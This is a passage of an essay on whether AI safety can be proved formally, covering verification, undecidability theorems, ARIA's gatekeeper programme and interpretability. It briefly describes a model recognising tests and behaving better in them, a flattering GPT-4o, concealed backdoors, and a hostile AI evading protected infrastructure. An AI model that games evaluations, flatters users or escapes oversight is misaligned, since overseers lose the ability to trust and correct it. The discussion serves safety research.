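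Andrew Dickson, who challenged the 2023 proposal in an essay of August 2024, starts from the point that proofs apply to systems of symbols. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that certain internal faults could not occur in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

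He added that a proof of safety for a drone or a DNA synthesiser would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were practical, some should already exist. One reader replied by pointing to a formal verification, published by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin in 2015, of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Another reader found that the proof covered part of the problem, and assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the system's advice and have no mechanical faults. So people can prove useful things about moving aircraft, but the result fits Dickson's description of what is possible, which is a guarantee about an approximation of the world.

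Dickson also objects that the worst threats are too complicated to model. He argued that to predict how a new virus would affect a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the body together for years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, which was close to the limit at the time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for one year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much computation, even if each were as simple as that cell and they never interacted. Misinformation may be even harder to model. A chatbot's developers don't know who will read an answer or where that person will repeat it, and a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

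A perfect simulator would also need to know the body's starting state. Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes for only one person.

The simulation argument is aimed at the first property in the table. Another reader objected that the proposals had included a narrower aim, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and that Dickson had attacked a much harder one. The objection is fair for the synthesiser, but it doesn't help with misinformation, where nobody has suggested an equivalent of the list of pathogens.

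Dickson also doubted that AI would remove these obstacles in time. He accepted that AI would get better at finding proofs, but said modelling and specification were harder. Experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, so he didn't expect AI with the abilities of a human expert to transform it. He concluded that major help would come only with superintelligence, if at all. This was too pessimistic for computer security, where AI systems already prove security properties of widely used code. Omohundro, who cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, was closer to the truth. But Dickson had expected AI to get better at finding proofs, and that improvement doesn't supply the measurements of people's bodies needed for modelling.

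The last limitation is that, although anyone can check a mathematical proof, the owner of a synthesiser must also know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, with no manufacturing faults or back doors. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which system is answering. Dickson therefore expects proofs about deployed systems to need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

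### Freezing water and a weight on a spring

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules. Omohundro replied that physics does. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. Exceptions might appear near black holes, in the early universe or at energies above 10¹¹ electronvolts, but chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

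One reader offered to bet against this, using water as an example. The reader argued that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea what happens when it freezes under pressure, which can produce unusual forms such as ice VII. Scientists find workable approximations by looking at real water, and use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors.

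Another reader defended the physics, arguing that a computer of unlimited power could calculate the right freezing point from the known equations with no adjustments. On real computers, physicists have to simplify in stages. They can't simulate an oxygen nucleus, with its 16 protons and neutrons, directly from quarks, so they treat the protons and neutrons as the basic objects. Then they treat the whole nucleus as one object and work out how nuclei and electrons form molecules. He argued that physicists know what they leave out at each stage and why it hardly matters. But he probably agreed with the first reader that formal verification would not close the gap.

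The two positions are compatible. Carroll claims that no everyday experiment would contradict the known laws, not that anyone can calculate the result of every experiment. A proof needs a proved limit on the error at every stage, which neither reader claimed to have. The second reader mentioned that for decades the standard method for calculating the band gap, a basic electrical property of semiconductors, gave values that were too small. He offered this as evidence that researchers were honest, because they didn't adjust the method to get the right answers. It also shows that scientists can use a method successfully for years while knowing that its answers are wrong. To use such a method in a proof, they would need to know that the error never exceeds some amount.

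Omohundro pointed out that a proof needn't simulate anything. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its distance from the resting point and v is its speed, then

m × (rate of change of v) = −kx.

The total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². Its rate of change is v × (m × rate of change of v + kx), which is 0 because the term in brackets is 0. So E never changes, and since ½kx² can't exceed E, the weight never moves further than √(2E/k) from the resting point. With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 centimetres.

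Friction would only reduce the energy, so the limit still holds even if nobody knows how much friction there is. This partly answers Dickson's demand for complete data, because a world model can be vague as long as its errors are on the safe side. The difficulty is finding a quantity like E. A reader thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find one for a complex mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still confine them within limits and prove that they stay there.

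### Designing for proof, and the adversary

Omohundro's main reply was that engineers can design systems so that proofs are possible, as the seL4 team did, instead of trying to prove things about arbitrary systems. He compared this with building bridges. The world has about 5 million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news because engineers follow precise rules based on equations, tests and tables of material strength. Those rules could be written in Lean, and an AI that designed a bridge could supply a proof that it had followed them.

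One reader objected that bridge rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that obeyed every rule and still fell down. Omohundro accepted that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack a specified class of adversaries could make, which requires a world model that includes the attacker as well as the bridge.

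Omohundro's own example of an attack on the layer beneath a proof is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain cells of computer memory over and over until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells. A proof that treats memory as perfect doesn't cover this. He proposes modelling the electrical effect as well, then using AI to rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the harmful patterns. That would deal with Rowhammer, but only because researchers already know about it.

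Choosing how much detail to model is a problem even without an attacker. In 2024 a container ship lost power and knocked down a bridge in Baltimore. A reader asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power. A model based on basic physics is far too complicated to use, while a circuit diagram treats power sources as never failing, which makes the proof trivial and worthless. Omohundro replied that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but they can limit the probability of failures and the damage they cause. He also wanted checkable records of how each part was made and maintained. The reader thought most accidents happen because managers cut corners and crews ignore manuals, which better designs wouldn't change. Omohundro expected robots to take over much of this work, under rules that software could enforce.

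Computer chips are in some ways an easy case for proof, because the designers control everything and the desired behaviour is exact. Even so, designers at the time still relied mainly on simulation for whole chips. One reader cited a 2023 proof that a circuit for division was correct, which took 7.5 hours of computing even after engineers had split the problem into parts. Omohundro answered that the tools used for such proofs search mechanically and use no higher mathematics, whereas AI could formalise the reasons engineers already have for thinking a chip works. Another reader noted that the 7.5 hours of computing is needed only once.

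### "Breaks nothing elsewhere"

A self-described supporter of proof-carrying code raised a more basic objection about specifications. A rule that a program must never run two motors in opposite directions is easy to state. The difficulty comes when the program is connected to the internet and must not break anything elsewhere. Some database server may have an unknown fault that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. The proof checker doesn't contain the code of every server in the world, so it can't check the requests against their faults.

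Writing the rule down makes the objection clearer. Let P be the program and E the rest of the world. The rule "for every possible E, P breaks nothing in E" is false for any program that sends messages, because for any message, one can imagine a server that crashes on receiving it. A program that sends no messages satisfies the rule but is useless. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to restrict E to certain kinds of world, and describing those worlds accurately requires knowing about the faults in them. The same reader thought DNA would be much harder than software, because a server at least has exact code that someone could in principle examine.

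Omohundro's emphasis on infrastructure partly avoids this problem. Engineers would prove that a particular server behaves correctly whatever messages it receives, rather than that an AI system will harm no server, so they would not need to understand how the AI system works. The server's code and the format of the possible messages are known, so both the system and its inputs can be described exactly. The seL4 proof works this way, since it shows that the kernel behaves correctly whatever programs run on it.

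However, the guarantee covers only what people have verified. One reader pointed out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place and avoid the protected infrastructure entirely. Omohundro called this a potentially huge problem. He ultimately wants all AI systems to be required to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before then the most dangerous. Nobody can redesign human bodies either, so the lock has to be on the synthesiser.

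### Whether verified tools can replace general AI

Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but denies that this could replace work on the safety of AI itself. He doesn't expect explicit programs to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If a verified program works better, people should use it, but they will keep using neural networks for other tasks, and the risks of those networks will remain. He thinks the networks themselves are too large to verify, since even a small language model has billions of weights.

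This objection doesn't affect a synthesiser's lock, because checking a signature doesn't require a neural network. It is much stronger against Tegmark and Omohundro's larger aim of deploying only verified programs, since vericoding hasn't produced a verified program comparable to a chatbot or a translator.

He also thinks that a world of safe tools wouldn't last. Suppose a company offers an AI that only answers questions. A customer can ask it for the best action, written as commands for a robot. A few lines of code that repeat the question and carry out the commands turn the tool into an agent. A proof about the tool's code wouldn't prevent this, since the tool would be doing what its specification allows.

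### Guaranteed Safe AI

In May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general scheme called Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a proof certificate that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The scheme covers many designs, and each part can be weaker or stronger. The weakest verifiers give no quantitative guarantee. Stronger ones calculate a limit on the probability of harm and approach the right answer at a known rate. The strongest use a proof checker to confirm a formal proof of the limit.

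Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme based on these ideas, gives an example of a specification: a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If W is a set of world models, this could mean

P_w(harm if the AI acts) − P_w(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε for every w in W.

The comparison matters because nobody can promise that a power cut will never happen, but an AI system that manages a power grid could be required not to make one much more likely. Using a set of models instead of one allows for things that nobody knows exactly, such as the friction in the spring example.

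Supporters of the scheme used it to answer Dickson, who had written that they mostly expected failure rates of 0%. One pointed out that a specification can permit a small probability of harm, and that not every verifier has to produce a formal proof. Dickson replied that this made little difference for the worst threats, because a synthesiser that produces a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time isn't acceptable. He also suspected that a guarantee with 50% confidence would need almost as detailed a model as a guarantee with nearly 100% confidence, and asked for counterexamples.

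The spring is a small counterexample, since a crude model can give a guaranteed limit if all its errors are on the safe side. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly wanted to keep the synthesiser's risk below a "conservatively specified bound". But if scientists know almost nothing about what a sequence does, the only conservative estimate of its risk is a high one, and the machine must not make it. Omohundro accepts this, and says that whoever builds the system should have to show that it is safe. In practice the machine would make only sequences that people had already studied, which is close to the rule about signatures.

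The scheme doesn't establish that the world model is right. Suppose a proof limits the added risk to one in a million for every model in W, and experts think there is a 1% chance that none of those models is accurate. The total added risk could then be as high as

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 1.0001%.

Almost all of it comes from doubt about the models, so a proof ten times as strong would hardly change the total. This supports Hatfield-Dodds's complaint that a world model only moves the problem. He would rather people list the specific threats that worry them and ask directly why each would or wouldn't occur. An explicit model does at least give critics something exact to examine. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists such models as a research priority, but says that models based on sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

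### What the British programme changed

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to put this scheme into practice in a programme that Dalrymple first directed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. In the original plan, one group would develop a common language for world models and specifications, with software to check certificates. A second would train AI to use it, and a third would apply the results in industry. ARIA hoped the programme would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind verifiable "gatekeepers".

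In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained why it had dropped the second part shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders thought they would more likely than not fund no team, because they expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities they needed. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. Ammann, now the programme's director, says it also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme has turned to making society more resilient, beginning with computer security.

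The new direction is close to Omohundro's. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets include the containment of AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs then took too much work for large systems, and ARIA hopes AI will change that.

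In May 2026 Ammann described the tools as fully funded but still under development. The plans for them take up several of the critics' points. One tool is a database that accepts a statement only with a proof, so that many AI agents can build on one another's work. As the agents do more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding software to help them find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. The programme's list of unsolved problems includes Dickson's last objection, which was about how someone who receives a proof can know that it concerns the system in front of them.

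For machines that act in the world, the programme is interested in certificates that work like the energy of the spring. Such a certificate is a function B of the system's state that is at most 0 in every starting state, above 0 in every dangerous state, and never increases as the system runs. If such a function exists, the system can never reach a dangerous state. Finding B may be very hard, so the programme would train a neural network to find it, and a small trusted checker would confirm that B has these properties. The guarantee then depends on the equations of motion and does not require understanding the network that found B.

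A monitor could also compare the world model with sensor readings while the system runs, and a backup controller could take over if something went wrong. This would reduce the danger from a faulty model of a power grid or a factory, which can often be put into a safe state. It would help less with a synthesiser, because the product can do harm long after it leaves the machine.

Ammann's plan lists about 40 possible applications, including compilers, medical devices and wastewater plants, but not DNA synthesis. Biology appears mainly under scientific modelling, for example of epidemics. Ammann writes that researchers in this area may have to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

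## Theorems that rule out a general test for safety

Dickson's objections were about what people can measure and model. Other critics argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety, even with exact knowledge of a system's code. They rely on older theorems, which researchers have recently adapted to AI, about questions that no computer program can answer.

### A program that is safe only if another never stops

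In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will halt or run forever. If a procedure D could do this, someone could write a program that runs D on its own code, loops forever if D answers "halts", and halts if D answers "runs forever". D would be wrong about that program either way.

Safety has the same limit. For any program M, we can write a program S that runs M in isolation and then, if M ever finishes, does something unsafe, such as opening a bank vault. S is safe exactly when M never halts, so a procedure that could judge the safety of every program could also tell whether any given M halts, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this limit to every property that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem doesn't cover properties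 of a program's text, such as its length.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program on an input as complex as the state of the world, and concluded that strict containment is impossible in theory and in practice.

Rice's theorem shows that every procedure fails on some program, but not that any particular program is beyond proof. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The safety of a similar program that looks for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis was also unproved until November 2026. Alpöge and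 Claude's proof of the hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, shows that this program would never open the safe.

### One system instead of all of them

As Omohundro told Dickson, an engineer needs a proof for only one system, and can design that system so that a proof exists. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) develop this argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no single procedure can judge every AI system. But developers can build an unlimited number of systems that have a given property by starting with a few components that provably have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

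The main example from Melo and colleagues uses a judge, a program J(i, o) that decides whether output o is acceptable for input i. The system runs a neural network, passes the output to J, and replaces anything J rejects with a harmless answer that J accepts. If the network and J always halt, every output the system gives satisfies J, and nobody has to understand how the network works. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing J is the hard part, so their design still faces the specification problem.

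Operating systems already take a similar approach to programs from outside. Linux has a verifier, eBPF, that admits small programs into the kernel only if it can prove them safe. It turns away some safe programs too, but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the verifier never promised to recognise every safe program. Pérez-Acle describes the general condition. If O is the set of programs a gatekeeper is obliged to admit and P is the set of all safe programs, the gatekeeper needs a checkable set A with

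O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Such a set can exist even when P itself has no test. The theorems are an obstacle only when O includes too much of P.

### A question a system can't answer about itself

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, but the result depends on their definitions. They call a system safe if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

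In the simplest version, an AI system A has to judge whether programs always halt. Let G be a program that queries A about G itself, then loops forever if A answers that G always halts and halts at once if A gives any other answer. The answer "always halts" would be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G always halts. People who trust A can follow this argument and know that G halts, but A can't give that answer without making it false.

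Retraining A to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new G for the retrained system. Letting A give probabilities doesn't help either. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that if those probabilities have to be within 0.25 of the truth, A must still abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on whether engineers can prove a powerful system safe. It defines "safe" as accurate, so a system that truthfully explained how to make a weapon would qualify. Its definition of "AGI" is so demanding that failing one contrived puzzle disqualifies a system. Another AI system that trusted A could solve the puzzle as easily as a person could, because G contradicts only A. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They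 add, more speculatively, that questions requiring a system to reason about its own answers may become less far-fetched as systems become more general.

### Complicated cases

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) considers single decisions instead of whole programs. Let x be a string of bits that records an input, the AI's output and a policy the output should satisfy, and let P(x) mean that the output satisfies the policy. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million random bits almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

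Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound proof system T, and for all large enough n, T can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

If it could, a short program could search through the proofs in T until it found one and then print the x it mentions. That program would need only a description of T and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For n = 1,000,000 that is 20 bits. So x would have a short description, contradicting the proof that it doesn't.

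Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all the compliant decisions above a certain complexity, but that doesn't follow. The argument works equally well without P(x), because it relies on T being unable to prove that x is complex, and a safety engineer has no reason to prove that. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay below 30 miles an hour. A record might contain a million random bits of camera noise and a speed of 25. The record is very complex, but checking that it complies takes one comparison.

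Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output. This is a reasonable way to avoid judging all possible behaviour in advance, but it would fail if the conclusion were right, because some acceptable outputs would have no proof.

### Rules that a finite record can settle

Pérez-Acle's own theorem is more informative for engineers, because it distinguishes between kinds of rule. In its setting, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper who can read the code must decide which ones may run. Every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time, but the programs themselves may run for any length of time.

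| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence clear every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, a record of its run up to that point proves the violation, but no record of a finite run can show that the program will never open it. Secrets are harder to check. If one report is shorter than the other, the program may have leaked something or may just be slower in one case. For the last rule, an answer today doesn't show that tomorrow's request will be answered, and a request that has had no answer may still get one.

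Some programs in the last column do have proofs, as seL4 does, but the theorem rules out a single set of checkable rules that covers them all. Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a program that a given set of rules must miss. The program searches for a proof, under those rules, of its own safety, and opens the safe if it finds one. Sound rules can never certify it, so it searches forever and does no harm. If the rules take n bits to write down, the program takes only slightly more. The gatekeeper loses very little by refusing this program, because it does nothing useful.

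The engineer's reply is weaker here than for a single system, because the gatekeeper doesn't design the programs. The gatekeeper can still require a proof with each program, as in proof-carrying code, and refuse any program without one. Pérez-Acle also suggests choosing rules that the gatekeeper can check from a finite record, such as a rule that a program must publish a signed statement before it acts. Once the program has done that, nothing it does later can break the rule. Compliance with such rules is easy to confirm, but it proves less than people usually want from a safety proof.

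### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about a system may stop applying when the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each version of a program into the next. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, and some other technical conditions hold, no procedure can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after a rewrite.

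Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can be certified to stay safe. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it again rules out only a procedure that works for every program. Consider a system that rewrites its planning software forever but must send each action through a fixed filter that it can't alter. One proof about the filter covers every version of the system. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted rewrites avoids the theorem, but this somewhat reduces the system's capacity to improve itself.

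The engineer's reply is weakest when the system can rewrite anything, including the filter. Each new version then needs its own proof, because a proof about one version doesn't cover the next. The system can either pause while a checker examines the new version, which may take a long time, or keep acting without a proof in the meantime.

Testing doesn't close this gap. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of programs in which version 10 behaves correctly on inputs 0 to 10 and wrongly on all larger inputs, version 11 behaves correctly on inputs 0 to 11, and so on. If testers add one input to their test set for each version, every version gets a perfect score despite being unsafe.

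An AI system might instead have to prove that its successor is safe before switching to it. This could work for a specific property, such as never writing outside a certain part of memory. Proving safety is harder if the successor will act on whatever it proves. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The current version therefore can't use such a proof system to show that everything its successor proves in the same system is true.

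Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI supervise the first. To judge everything a general system might do, the supervisor would have to be just as general, so it would need a supervisor too, and so on. This is a good objection to relying on a supervisor's verdict, but it doesn't apply to a supervisor that supplies a formal proof, because a small, fixed checker can confirm the proof.

### Finite networks and the cost of certainty

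Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a trained network of fixed size whose inputs have a limited length. The network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and always halts. There are only finitely many inputs, so a procedure that tries them all always gives the right answer.

The cost makes this useless for a language model. Such models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are

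50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

possible inputs.

Developers can also lose the guarantee of halting when they build an agent around a model. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent may never finish, because it calls the model repeatedly until the model signals that the task is done. A fixed limit on the number of steps restores the guarantee and makes the safety of the whole agent decidable again, though there are even more cases to check.

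Gumbau Mezquita objects that being finite isn't enough to make safety decidable, citing a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no procedure can decide whether safety properties hold across all possible finite machines. But a deployed AI system runs on particular machines, and for those the question is still decidable.

Pérez-Acle's result about time limits is closer to the practical problem. If the rule is only that a program must not open the safe within T steps, a gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check whether it does. No gatekeeper can be much faster on every program. If one always gave the right answer in well under T steps, someone could write a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then uses the remaining time to do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. A machine with m bits of memory can take up to 2ᵐ steps before it repeats a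 state, so checking every program for such a machine may take about that long.

This limit also applies to gatekeepers that judge every program correctly. The seL4 proof and the compact proofs for small transformers relied on some regularity in the system to avoid checking every input. A theorem about all programs can't show whether a large language model has enough regularity for a similar proof.

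### The cost of finding a circuit

If proofs depend on regularities, it matters how hard those regularities are to find. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines how hard it is to tell whether a simple network, made of layers of ReLU neurons, contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network, either on one chosen input or on every input.

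Both questions are NP-hard, like the problem of verifying a network, so nobody knows a method that is always fast. The proof starts with another NP-hard problem, finding a group of a given size in which everyone knows everyone else. It builds a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. With suitable weights, the network has a working circuit of at most 12 neurons exactly when some four people all know one another. That circuit contains four neurons for the people, six for the pairs and the two extra ones. A fast method for finding small circuits could therefore be used to find such groups quickly.

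Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the problem stays hard when the weights or the circuit must be small. If NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, no fast method can find circuits arbitrarily close in size to the smallest one, or always come within a fixed number of neurons of it. These two results don't rule out rougher guarantees, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

A safety proof doesn't need the smallest circuit, however. Hadad and colleagues, who used a verifier to certify circuits in image networks, looked for circuits that are minimal in a weaker sense, which takes far fewer checks. In a network with 1,000 components, about ten checks are enough to find a circuit with at least one part that can't be removed. Finding a circuit in which no single part can be removed may take up to about a million checks. Each check can still be slow, because the verifier has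 to cover a whole region of inputs.

The difficulty also depends on the size of the problem. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) reports a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a set of ambiguous instructions has a consistent interpretation. If each ambiguous term has two meanings, 30 terms have about a billion combinations, which a computer can check quickly. With 300 terms, there are far too many to try, so a general method would need a way to avoid checking most of them.

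Someone can also deliberately make a network hard to understand. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they can hide behaviour in it that no efficient inspection will find.

### Whether trained networks resemble the worst case

All these results allow for networks and programs built to be as difficult as possible. Pérez-Acle tested how often difficult programs arise by chance, using 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for only 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running them for 128 steps missed none at any length. Programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper always succeeded unless the gatekeeper used the entire time limit. These figures exclude programs whose safety Pérez-Acle couldn't determine, and they may not hold for longer programs or for code that people and AI systems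 actually write.

A trained network isn't random, and usually nobody has built it to resist analysis. Hadad and colleagues found certified circuits in some trained networks within minutes, despite the worst-case results. But networks can also be hard to understand for reasons unrelated to these theorems. ARC's network with 432 weights has only 16 hidden neurons, so a computer could go through all 65,536 possible sets of neurons, and worst-case complexity is irrelevant. ARC's researchers still couldn't explain how the network reaches its accuracy, because they had no way to describe what most of the neurons do.

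Training could also push networks towards the worst case. If developers reward a model for passing an inspection, training may favour whatever the inspection misses, including concealed misbehaviour. This worry isn't purely theoretical, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. But Anthropic's researchers exposed the problem by subtracting a single direction from the model's activations, so it was very far from the worst case, in which no efficient inspection can find the behaviour.

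Nobody has shown where large language models lie between these extremes, but developers can use a sound verifier without knowing. If a network is too hard to analyse, the verifier will run out of time without finding a proof, and the developers will have to decide whether to deploy the network without one.

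## Whether pessimism about understanding makes itself true

Worst-case theorems leave open how hard it is to understand the networks that developers actually train. Researchers who assume that it is too hard may never find out. The worry has four steps:

1. Researchers believe that nobody can understand neural networks.
2. They therefore put little effort into understanding networks, and choose designs without asking how easy each one would be to understand.
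3. The networks stay opaque.
4. Researchers take the opacity as confirmation of what they believed.

This argument is a reconstruction that builds on a remark by Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote in 2023 that many researchers "seem resigned" to treating advanced AI as a black box, and called this resignation too pessimistic. They also suspected that some younger researchers equate AI with neural networks without realising it, and such researchers would be unlikely to look for other designs. But they didn't claim that resignation keeps networks opaque. Tegmark used the phrase "too pessimistic" again in the 2025 talk, but about companies racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.

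One alignment researcher stated the link between the first two steps directly in an essay, calling the belief harmful because it gives people an excuse not to study their models. The researcher proposed making understandability a design goal. This would mean retraining a language model with many designs and settings, and measuring how easily a particular fact could be suppressed in each version.

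### Little effort or little return

Failure is weak evidence when few people have tried. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the problem is solvable, and that if it is, every 1,000 person-years of research have a 10% chance of solving it. After the first 1,000 person-years without success, the chance that it is solvable falls only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

After 20,000 person-years without success, it falls to 11%. So anyone who cites opacity as evidence has to say how much work people have put into removing it.

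For decades, researchers put very little effort into understanding AI models. Amodei recalls that the conventional wisdom was that understanding them was impossible, until Chris Olah became one of the first people to attempt it systematically. That period fits well with the argument that pessimism about understanding makes itself true. The effort was still relatively small in early 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, guess in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that interpretability then had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much funding. About a decade ago, they urged a large charitable foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to, but the foundation didn't.

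But a small share of a huge industry can still be a lot of work, and the rival explanation is that researchers have made a serious effort with little result. Google DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering after trying it, and Hendrycks judges the whole field's record similarly. Their pessimism came from experience, so the first two steps of the argument don't describe them.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the field is underfunded and its problem very hard. They compare language models with Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, whose engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that, by that standard, researchers have less than a thousandth of the understanding they need, though the two admit they didn't calculate the figure. They also describe how researchers at a laboratory called Transluce corrected a small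 language model that ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that some of the most active parts of the model had to do with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but noted that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

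Both sides compare the problem with biology. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in effect, that biologists already know more about organs than anyone knows about the inside of a language model, even though they can't locate every atom. Biology is a much older and richer field, so the comparison doesn't show whether neural networks are poorly understood because of too little effort or because the problem is hard.

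Potts has better evidence that effort produces useful results. In 2013, two researchers developed a way to trace an image classifier's outputs back to parts of the input, and used it to design one of the best classifiers of the time. The discovery of induction heads, components that continue a repeated pattern, later helped people design better models of another type. Potts also notes that researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. That argument is weaker because it considers only ideas that succeeded after being mocked, and ignores those that were rightly mocked.

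Potts concedes that he has no success story on safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the fault. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on hostile testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year came closer to the success he wanted, since it exposed a fault that ordinary tests had missed.

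To find out whether neglect or difficulty is the obstacle, researchers could put more effort into explaining a fixed set of networks, such as ARC's collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. If the obstacle is neglect, people should be able to explain larger and larger networks as more of them work on it, whereas if it is difficulty, progress should stall at a few dozen weights. AI may soon make this experiment practical, and ARC is already hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible. If thousands of capable AI agents studied the network with 432 weights for a year and still couldn't account for its accuracy, it would be hard to blame a lack of effort.

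A separate experiment could test the claim about design by comparing ordinary networks with equally capable ones trained to be understandable. OpenAI's models with mostly zero weights were easier to trace but needed far more computing power. If understandable models needed 20% more computing power at every scale, opacity would largely be a choice. But if the extra amount doubled with every improvement in capability, developers would have a strong reason to accept opacity even if they hadn't given up on understanding.

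### Christiano's two bets

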